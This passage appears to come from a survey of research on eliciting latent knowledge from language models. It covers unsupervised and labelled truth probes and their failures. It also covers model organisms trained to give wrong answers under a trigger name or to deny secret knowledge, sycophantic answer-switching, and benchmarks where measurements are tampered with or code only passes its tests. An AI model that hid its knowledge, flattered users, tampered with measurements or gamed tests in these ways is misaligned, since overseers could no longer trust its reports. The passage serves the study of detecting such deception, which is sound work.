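The last test varied the prompt's wording without adding anything misleading. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers compared a plain prompt with one that included an added instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. If a probe detected the model's knowledge, the instruction should make little difference. On Chinchilla, however, it made all three methods more accurate, particularly PCA and k-means. The effect on the other two models was less systematic.

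In all of these experiments, a probe trained with labels still worked well, so the right answer was present in the activations. The unsupervised methods picked out whatever was most prominent, which in ordinary datasets often happens to be the right answer.

The researchers were less sure what the probes had learned instead. A probe that predicts Alice's opinion might detect a representation of what Alice believes, or it might equally detect something trivial, such as whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt. A future method with a stricter consistency check could rule out bananas and repeated words, but probably not another person's beliefs, which are about as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expected models to represent a great many such viewpoints, since predicting text from the internet requires some idea of what different political groups,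 cultures and famous people think. If so, Burns's plan to list the few truth-like features and choose among them would fail.

They had no clear experimental example of this. They tried to find a case where CCS picked out the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but mostly got inaccurate probes that disagreed with one another. They still thought the idea was probably right.

Five of the paper's six authors polled one another. They were more than 95 per cent confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful in aligning AI, and 70 per cent confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They listed three things that would change their minds: evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it attributes to others, good reason to think that a particular loss picks out the model's own knowledge, or an objective way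 to tell whether a discovered feature is the right one.

### How much the loss contributes

If the CCS loss can't single out truth, something else must explain the good results on ordinary datasets. Burns and colleagues had already reported that PCA on the differences between contrast pairs, with no CCS loss, averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy, against 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons, another alignment researcher, with pointing out in 2023 that the simpler method is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective, which implies that most of the accuracy comes from writing each question out with both answers and comparing the activations, rather than from the loss.

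Farquhar and colleagues found further support for this when CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Two methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on about 68 per cent of questions, with both right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. Higher agreement than that means they tend to make the same mistakes.

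It would be wrong to conclude that consistency plays no part, however, because PCA on contrast pairs rewards it too. Let X and Y be the scores that a direction assigns to the two texts in a pair. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY.

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. PCA finds the direction with the largest variance, so its result should be close to what CCS was designed to find.

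In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) reran CCS with a modified version of the original code on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict the next word. Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. Some results favoured CCS. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did almost as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS had found something the datasets share.

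Other results made the accuracy of CCS less impressive. Roger tested untrained probes with random weights, and they averaged 75 per cent on some easy datasets. Part of the reason is that random probes, like CCS probes, are scored using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" gives the higher accuracy. Fifty per cent is clearly the wrong baseline, and Roger recommended comparing any new method with random probes.

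Roger also trained 20 CCS probes one after another, each restricted to directions at right angles to those already found. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction reduced it from 92 to 91 per cent. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it could be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

A member of the CCS team replied in the comments and agreed with much of the analysis, but not with that conclusion, because twenty directions need not represent twenty different concepts. Suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). Either number alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the two directions contain the same information even though they are at right angles. For ELK, it would matter whether the probes give different answers, and Roger had not shown that they do.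 The reply also pointed out that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy reduces errors fivefold, which is a large improvement over a random probe.

The reply seems right on both points, but another of Roger's findings is harder to answer. On questions outside the training set, CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4, which has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2. Their loss was high because they often rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false. A probe that does this can still answer correctly. If it outputs 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No", the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 is 0.625, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "yes" even though the two outputs contradict each other.

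The reply was that accuracy matters more than loss and that researchers could include the difficult questions in the unlabelled training data. That is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way to sort statements into two groups. But it abandons the original reason to expect the groups to correspond to truth, which was that the probe had found something consistent.

### Repairs and re-tests

Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with one that has an adjustable setting. At one value, the resulting probe is almost identical to the CCS probe, and at another it seems to be somewhat more accurate.

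In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama 2 using one half of the original CCS loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 per cent with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60 and 70 per cent with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which encodes the logic of negation, was therefore the less important half. The confidence loss was introduced to stop the probe from always outputting 0.5, but it also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, which helps explain why CCS finds whatever is prominent.

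Schouten and Bloem's fix is to look for *relative* consistency. Adding the two activations in a pair cancels out whatever is opposite in them and leaves what they have in common. A good direction is one in which this sum is small compared with how much the activations vary in that direction. Finding it is a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point.

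They also found cases in which CCS clearly beats PCA. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the activations at the answer, but the table gives the accuracy when the probe uses those at the full stop after the statement.

| Dataset | CCS (median) | PCA | Schouten and Bloem's repair (lower of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Locations of cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
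| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| Spanish–English translation | 99% | 99% | 99% |

On three of the five datasets, PCA is close to chance while CCS is over 90% accurate. Emmons's conclusion therefore holds for the original experiments but not everywhere. When truth is not the most prominent difference between the two texts, requiring consistency can help a lot. The main objection remains, however, because the combination of label and "Banana" is also opposite in the two halves of every pair, so it satisfies relative consistency just as well as truth does.

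Another extension tests whether a probe's outputs stay coherent when a statement is negated or rephrased. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) paired harmful statements with harmless ones, such as a slur and its denial, and gave the probe each statement with both answers. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with a meaningless string. Scores fell in models that had separated the two kinds of statement well, which suggests that the probe responds to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. But the harmless statements in this data are also the ones people approve of, so the test cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for approval.

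The most demanding re-test is *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger. It tests CCS, PCA and several other methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. They argue that earlier datasets were too convenient in three ways: no other feature was more prominent than truth, the datasets contained equal numbers of true and false statements, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these conveniences.

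In one test, methods had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from a pair. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This repeats the Alice experiment on a newer model and a task with objectively right answers, and it also shows roughly how much each distraction matters.

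They also used comments by politicians and others that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a comment was factually correct, almost every method sorted the comments by political leaning. Only combinations of many PCA probes classified factual correctness more accurately than political leaning.

The equal numbers of true and false statements matter because of the normalisation step. If the answer to every question in the training set is "yes", then every "Yes" text is true, and subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts removes the activations for truth along with those for the word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had raised this problem earlier, pointing out that Burns and colleagues used balanced data throughout. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so CCS might not really be unsupervised.

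Canavan and colleagues found that unbalanced training data hurt performance in some cases but not others. When all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse. When all were *incorrect*, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers because they had the same reason to expect worse results. They then tried sequences of computer commands, nearly all safe, as they would be in practice. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With 99 or 100 per cent safe examples, no method that learned from this data exceeded 75 per cent.

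One test mixed maths problems with questions of political opinion, which have no definite answers. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every unsupervised method tested was about equally confident about both.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining many probes and adding some labelled easy questions. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They worry most that nobody would notice the failures. Unsupervised methods are most useful when people don't have the right answers, but without those answers people can't tell a probe for political leaning from a probe for truth.

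People still use CCS, mainly for more modest purposes. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when language models make things up, includes it as one of its detectors. The benchmark's implementation uses labelled examples to decide which way round to read the probe's output, which the CCS loss, introduced in 2022, does not determine.

### What the proof refuted and what the experiments refuted

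The argument for CCS was that truth is consistent, so a search for consistency should find it. This relied on a guess that few other features of a language model are consistent in the same way.

The proof refutes the argument. It didn't require a language model, so someone could have written it the day the CCS paper appeared, and ARC had even argued a year before CCS that a dishonest reporter can fake consistency. But the proof doesn't refute the guess, because it covers every possible yes-or-no feature, including features that no real model represents, whereas the guess was only about features that a linear probe can find in trained networks. If truth had been the only prominent feature of that kind, CCS would have worked despite the proof.

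The experiments refuted the guess and also showed things that nobody could have derived on paper. One mention of Alice's opinion is enough to mislead a probe on Chinchilla, while a probe on a model trained to follow instructions is harder to mislead. A character's agreement distracts a probe much more than a change of tense does. Facts like these are most of what one wants to know for average-case ELK. They added little to worst-case ELK, because ARC already had a counterexample and did not need to observe it in practice.

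Still, the experimenters would have been less likely to run the right test without the theory, even though the test took little work once someone had thought of it. CCS had done well on the ten datasets Burns and colleagues tried because the truth was usually prominent in them, and it would probably have done just as well on ten more of the same sort. Farquhar and colleagues say that their theorems motivated the banana test, in which a random word in the prompt serves as the arbitrary feature h.

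The 2026 tests were more realistic, with newer models, harder data and more methods, but the probes again found whatever was most prominent. Running CCS on another model would probably add little. Researchers still need to find a property that a model's own knowledge has and Alice's opinion lacks. The talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* suggests using interpretability to look for differences in how a network represents the two, but nobody has yet turned that into a loss function. Farquhar and colleagues also asked for better test cases in which researchers know what the model knows, because without them it would be hard to tell whether a probe had found the right property.

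## How simply do models represent truth?

Burns set out the wider case for CCS in a post in December 2022. Christiano replied in the comments that the core question was how simply models represent truth, not whether training uses labels. If a model represents truth simply enough, he argued, an unsupervised method works, and so does a method that trains on human labels and penalizes complexity. He wrote that if a linear probe can read the truth from a model's activations, then answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the ways to cheat described in ARC's report.

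### The simplicity hypothesis

Burns argued that very capable language models will represent truth in a simple way. Suppose someone gives such a model a list of questions that no human can answer, each with its correct answer. A good predictor of text should continue the list with more correct answers if it can. To do so, it has to represent whether the text so far is true, much as current models represent whether a review is positive because that helps them predict the next sentence.

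Christiano accepted the first step, and also the second on a suitable reading of "represent". But a network can represent something in a form that is hard to read. The hypothesis he wanted to test compares two readers of the same activations. One reports what the model's knowledge implies is true. The other uses that knowledge to work out whichever answer gets the lowest training loss, which may be the answer a human labeller would give. If C is the length of a reader's shortest description, given that the model already exists, the hypothesis is

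C(report the truth) < C(minimize the loss).

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 activations at each position in each layer, so a linear probe on one layer consists of 4,096 weights and a threshold. A dishonest reader, which reports what a human labeller would say, would need far more numbers if it had to contain its own model of the labeller. But if the language model already computes what the labeller would say, and a linear probe can read that too, the dishonest reader also needs only 4,097 numbers. Finding that a linear probe can read the truth therefore supports only half of the hypothesis, which also requires that nothing else that fits the labels is as easy to read.

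Christiano thought the hypothesis was more likely true than not, at least for some time after models pass human level, and called testing it a key priority for alignment. Burns put the chance at about 75 to 80 per cent and guessed that Christiano's figure might be 60. Much of Burns's confidence came from the possibility that, if a model doesn't represent truth simply by default, a different prompt or a small change in training might make it do so.

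Christiano, the theorist, and Burns, the experimenter, largely agreed, and both thought that experiments would have to settle the question. Christiano wrote that the scenario in which all of Burns's approaches fail "just seems kind of crazy", and he described ARC's focus on those failures as a methodological decision. A researcher can therefore believe that truth is probably simple to read from a model and still work on worst-case ELK, which has to cover the models where it isn't.

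Christiano's main doubt was about knowledge that a model never connects to language. Burns had raised the same worry with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games better than any human but cannot put its knowledge of them into words. Language models are trained on many true sentences, which encourages them to represent whether a sentence is true. A program that has only ever played Go gets no such training, so Christiano wanted to know whether methods like CCS would work on one. Burns was already thinking about such experiments. The probe studies described below all used language models reading or writing sentences, so they don't resolve this doubt.

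### Labelled probes and the word "not"

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and a statement's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), reported that such *truth directions* carry over to new topics and sentence structures. For instance, a direction found with statements about the locations of cities could also separate true from false statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

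*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could explain the probe's accuracy. It trains classifiers on the words and short phrases in the statements, with no access to a language model. After training on statements about cities, both with and without "not", the wording-only classifier got 50 per cent of negated translation statements right, which is chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96 per cent on Llama 2 13B and 99 per cent on Llama 2 70B, so the wording cannot explain their success.

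The probes did less well in the same comparison when the statements were about numbers. After training on statements such as "sixty is larger than fifty", the wording-only classifier got every statement of the form "fifty is smaller than sixty" wrong, presumably because it had learned that a statement is true when the bigger number comes first. The probe on the 13B model got only 7 per cent right. The probe on the 70B model got 55 per cent right, so it did not make the same systematic mistake, but it did little better than guessing.

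Negation causes a similar failure. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained on ordinary statements, and found that the probes failed when "not" was added to those statements. Bürger and colleagues explained why in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions that both separate true statements from false ones when no statement contains "not". One tracks truth, and the other reverses when the statement is negated.

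An invented example shows how this misleads a probe. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let s be 1 if the statement pairs a city with its own country and −1 if it pairs the city with the wrong country, whether or not the statement contains "not". In training data without negation, t and s are always equal, so the labels don't determine how much weight the probe gives to each. Suppose the probe learns the score t + 2s and calls a statement true if the score is positive.

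| Statement | True? | t | s | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe classifies the first two statements correctly and the last two incorrectly. If the training data include negated statements, s no longer predicts the labels, so the probe has to rely on t.

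In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for the two directions at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that kind. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and it became good at both kinds only in the middle layers.

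The relative strength of the two directions explains the change. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the direction that tracks truth accounted for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In later layers, the direction that tracks truth became dominant. The two directions that Bürger and colleagues found seem to be a stage in the model's computation, at which it has linked Paris with France but has not finished processing how "not" changes the sentence.

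More capable models may also handle negation better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported had more to do with the language models than with the probes. It trains probes on ordinary statements and tests them on negated ones, covering six topics in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to harder sets of quiz and exam questions. However, the study counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. Its largest model also belongs to a newer generation, so the improvement may not come from size.

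Research on negation is a good example of progress through more experiments, without a new theory of truth. One group found a failure on negated statements, another found its cause in the activations, and a third found where in the network it disappears. But someone first had to think of testing negation. A developer who tested only ordinary statements would have seen a nearly perfect probe at layer 4 and had no reason to distrust it.

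### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to judge a statement. Some statements required the model to recall one or two facts. Others required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", or arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

Probes for single facts transferred well to statements that combine two facts, but not to counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Performance began to drop at lists of three. With two cities, the model can check each fact separately, but longer lists require it to keep count. Similarly, a probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

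Models may not have computed the answers to harder questions by the last word of the statement, where Poulis and colleagues read the activations. Poor probe results on those questions therefore don't establish that models represent the truth about them in a more complicated form. The distinction matters because ELK only concerns knowledge the model has. The 0.82 on five cities shows that the activations contain much information that the two-city probe misses, so that probe did fail to transfer. For three-operation sums, the model's lack of an answer is at least as good an explanation, since in one set-up even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59. Comparing the probes with the model's own answers would help to decide between these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues left that for later. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none that reason step by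 step before answering.

The prompt also made a large difference. The researchers presented each statement either on its own or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two conditions were almost at right angles, but different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. Probes trained on two-operation sums also transferred better to facts about cities when the prompt included a question. Their average AUROC was then 0.96, whereas without a question they transferred only weakly.

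This supports Burns's idea that a suitable prompt can make truth easier to read, but the probe may instead be detecting the answer the model is about to give. The prompt includes the question "Is the following correct?", and the probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its first word. A probe that detects the coming "yes" or "no" would transfer very well from arithmetic to cities, because the model gives the same kind of answer to both. It would be useless for ELK, since anyone could get the same information by letting the model answer.

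### One direction or many

If every topic had its own truth direction, a reader would need a separate set of weights for each, and honest reporting would be less simple than it looks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth:

- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water;
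- logical inferences;
- facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- ethical judgements about everyday behaviour.

A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the other four. This is stronger evidence for a shared direction than transfer from one set of facts to another, because a statement about Frodo and a statement about boiling water are true for very different reasons. However, a language model wrote most of the statements, in matched true and false versions, and may have left subtle traces that distinguish the two.

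Other researchers had reported that the truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, which suggested separate representations. Ying and colleagues think the usual way of measuring angles is misleading. It treats all directions in the activation space alike, although the activations in their data vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions to any important extent. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give almost the same answers. So for two probes with weights w and v, they compute

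wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data, a table of how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Without Σ, this would be the ordinary cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

For example, a model might have two activations that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. With the covariance included, their similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because both probes respond mainly to the first activation. In Ying and colleagues' data, the measure that includes covariance explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary one. The nearly right angles that Poulis and colleagues found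 between probes for different prompts may therefore exaggerate how much the probes differ, although the probes also lost accuracy when used on the other prompt.

In Ying and colleagues' tests, probes trained on the five kinds of truth transferred poorly to two kinds of dishonest answer, scoring about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the data, including the dishonest answers, did well on every kind. A general truth direction therefore exists, but training on a few kinds of truth doesn't find it. They conclude that general and specialised directions coexist, and warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new forms of deception.

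They could also extract five accurate, general directions at right angles to one another. Like the 20 directions Roger found with CCS, these five need not be separate representations. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger also removed the single direction from the average activations of false statements to the average of true ones. Both CCS and labelled probes then fell to about 50 per cent accuracy, so that direction had contained all the information a linear probe could use.

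The same thing would happen with any labels, such as whether a statement contains the letter "e", so this isn't strong evidence that models represent truth simply. Removing that direction makes the two groups' averages equal, so any linear probe then gives both groups the same average score. The usual loss for a linear probe is convex, which means that the loss at an average score is never more than the average loss. A probe that gives every statement the same score therefore does at least as well as any other linear probe on those data.

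To test whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the internal computation of Llama 3.1 8B while it judged right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Most specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. One of ARC's signs that a model knows a fact is that it predicts better because something inside it tracks that fact. The general direction didn't show this sign in the experiment, though the effects were small and the questions covered only factual knowledge.

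### Truth, common opinion and the model's own answer

A successful truth probe may detect what is true, what people say is true, or what the model is about to output. All three agree for "Paris is in France", and they still agree when researchers change the topic or add "not". Testing a probe across such statements can show that it doesn't rely only on wording, but not which of the three it detects.

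There is better evidence that probes can differ from outputs. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. But Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and others in which probes on models instructed to deceive matched the instructed answers instead of the facts.

Ying and colleagues' first set of dishonest answers are examples of *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. They asked a model science and maths questions, then asked again after an invented expert had stated an answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie, and compared these cases with ones in which the model kept its own answer. A probe for the model's original belief should distinguish the two kinds of case, but the probes trained on the five kinds of truth performed close to chance.

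However, the model may not have been lying, because it can be reasonable to change your mind about a maths question when someone with a doctorate in the subject disagrees with you. A probe trained on these cases separates them, but it might be detecting that the user disagreed with the model's first answer.

The second set reverses what the user expects. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers count a *true* statement as a lie because the user has asked for false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have one near 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither, so the probes seem to have learned a mixture of the two that works only when they agree.

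| Test | Separates truth from what informed people say? | Separates truth from the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| New topics and negation | No | No |
| Counting and arithmetic | No | No, without a record of the model's answers |
| Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions | No | Yes |
| Sycophantic answers | No | Yes, unless the model changed its mind |
| Reversed expectations | Only from what this user expects | Yes, if the model would follow the prompt |

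Training can also change how easily probes can read truth from a model. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the original version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the version its developers later trained as a chat assistant. This gives some weight to an objection another commenter made to Burns in 2022, that a method relying on an incidental property of networks may stop working once developers use it as a training target. Burns replied that reading the truth from a model without training against the probe would already be valuable.

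The first column of the table is the harder problem for the simplicity hypothesis. Language models learn by predicting what people write, and computing what people would say helps with that. Burns suspected that this was what a linear probe found in the models of 2022. If a linear probe can read both what people would say and the truth, a penalty on complexity does little to favour a reader that reports the truth. Christiano's comparison favours the honest reader only when the dishonest one has to compute for itself what would look true.

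Burns had suggested distinguishing a probe for human opinion from a probe for the model's knowledge by testing them on questions about which people have no idea. The probe for human opinion should give a probability near 50 per cent, while the probe for the model's knowledge should give one near 0 or 100 per cent. One commenter objected that people are sometimes confident and wrong. Burns answered that researchers can choose the questions, and the commenter agreed that the approach might work.

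It does require probes whose confidence is informative, and the unsupervised probes that Canavan and colleagues tested had about the same confidence on political opinions as on maths. It also requires a model that contains information people lack, or one that developers have deliberately given information that contradicts its labels.

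## What can be learned from models built to hide what they know?

Researchers can build a model that hides what it knows by choosing something for it to know and training it to answer as if it didn't. They then check whether a probe or some other method recovers the knowledge. They can score the method because they chose the answer. If a model had learned to hide something on its own, they wouldn't know what to look for. Researchers call the models they build this way *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

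### Alice and Bob

The simplest design comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, in which Alex Mallen and three colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 12 sets of two-choice questions, using a separate copy for each set, to make 96 *quirky models*. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes mistakes if it contains "Bob". The mistakes follow a consistent rule rather than just reversing the right answers. In addition problems, Bob's sums have a first digit that is one too high, so for 27 + 41 the model accepts 68 with Alice and 78 with Bob.

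The most important test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles a case where overseers can check only easy answers and the model is truthful only where they can check. The test also shows whether the probe detects the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, which Alice's questions can't show because the two are the same for her.

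Probes on the middle layers mostly kept detecting the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. The best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs like those in CCS, reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. The better-known figure of 89 per cent comes from an easier test, in which the probe had trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty.

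CCS recovered 54 per cent after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent after training on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. CCS can train on the hard questions because it doesn't need labels, but doing so didn't help.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector inspired by ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection. They ran a truth probe at every layer, recorded the usual pattern of outputs on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new case departed from it. With the best probes, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It was almost perfect on most of the arithmetic datasets and weaker on three datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes. But the name "Bob" may affect the probes' outputs directly, so part of that score could come from recognising the prompt rather than the error.

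These results are good evidence that a model can still represent the right answer while it gives a wrong one. They don't show that a probe can find the truth where people are mistaken, because Alice is always right. Mallen and colleagues also point out that their models have one mechanism that tracks the truth and another that produces Bob's answers, whereas a more worrying model might use a single mechanism for every question, one that departs from the truth only when nobody can check the answer.

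### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) came closer to that case in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and rebuilt the SmartVault as a collection of short computer programs. In each program, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one example, the protector rigs the shine reading and the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

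A language model learns to predict the measurements from the code. The detector's designer gets 5,000 *trusted* programs, in which no tampering succeeds, and 20,000 *untrusted* ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone, and these fakes are not labelled. The detector has to rank programs where the diamond is still there above the fakes. This is a small version of ARC's puzzle, with the measurements in place of the human's belief.

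One method uses examples of failed tampering. If some measurements indicate a diamond and others don't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate these mixed cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which every measurement was positive. Another method was to look for positive cases that the network processed differently from the trusted ones. A third was to remove from the activations the direction that best separated good measurements from bad, then train a probe on what was left.

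They built three other tasks with the same structure. The second column shows how well the language model could predict individual measurements.

| Task | AUROC for measurements | How well methods found the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | 0.97 | Four methods clearly beat simple fine-tuning |
| Did an AI in a story earn its profit, or fool the auditor? | 0.92 | The probe for failed tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
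| Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | 0.84 | The same probe beat simple fine-tuning, but not by enough to match a probe trained on true labels |
| Is a program correct, or does it only pass its tests? | 0.77 | No method improved much on simple fine-tuning |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the diamond task. The results section says no method came close to a probe trained on true labels, while the summary says four did. In the last two tasks, the language model predicted measurements poorly, and failed tampering left no strong evidence. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the methods or the datasets were at fault.

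These models learned whatever they represent about the diamond by predicting measurements, as ARC's predictor does, and nobody planted an answer in them. Mallen and colleagues count this as a weakness, because a capable model would have more knowledge of the truth than these models were given. It seems at least as much a strength, since the knowledge arises in the way ARC described. But people wrote all the tampering by hand, and anyone who can read Python can work out whether the diamond is still in the list.

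### Does the model believe the secret?

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret and deny having it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, and another obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt. A third answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The training data never state the word or the gender, so the models had to infer them. On tests that required the secret, they did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompts.

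A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. *Black-box* techniques, which work only through text, helped it most, particularly those that make the audited model continue a text someone else has begun. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the instruction and the gender, but did much worse on the word. *White-box* techniques, which read activations, helped less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations at that moment may not contain the secret.

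In an earlier draft, white-box techniques looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The training data were small and one-sided, which left traces of the secret in the activations even where it was irrelevant to the model's response. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the data. A less careful team could easily have published a method that seemed successful but detected only the traces left by training the secret into the model.

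In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind raise a more basic objection. Fine-tuning changes what a model does, but not necessarily what it believes. An opossum that plays dead deceives its predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. They suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appears is more like the opossum. A detector that works on such a model might miss one that deceives by reasoning about what others will believe, and vice versa.

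The difference between instinct and intention matters less for ELK. A quirky model doesn't need to intend anything as long as it represents the right answer, and probes could read that answer almost as well with Bob in the prompt as with Alice. But Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume the knowledge they want to elicit is there just because they tried to plant it. They have to check, using the same uncertain methods they would need for any other model.

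Prompts cause similar trouble. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so when questioned, which looks more like a changed belief than a lie. In a scenario from a widely used honesty test, Gemini played a guard who assures the president that secret documents are safe. It added descriptions of the guard's posture and gaze, as a novelist might, and it is hard to say whether writing a character's lies in this way counts as lying.

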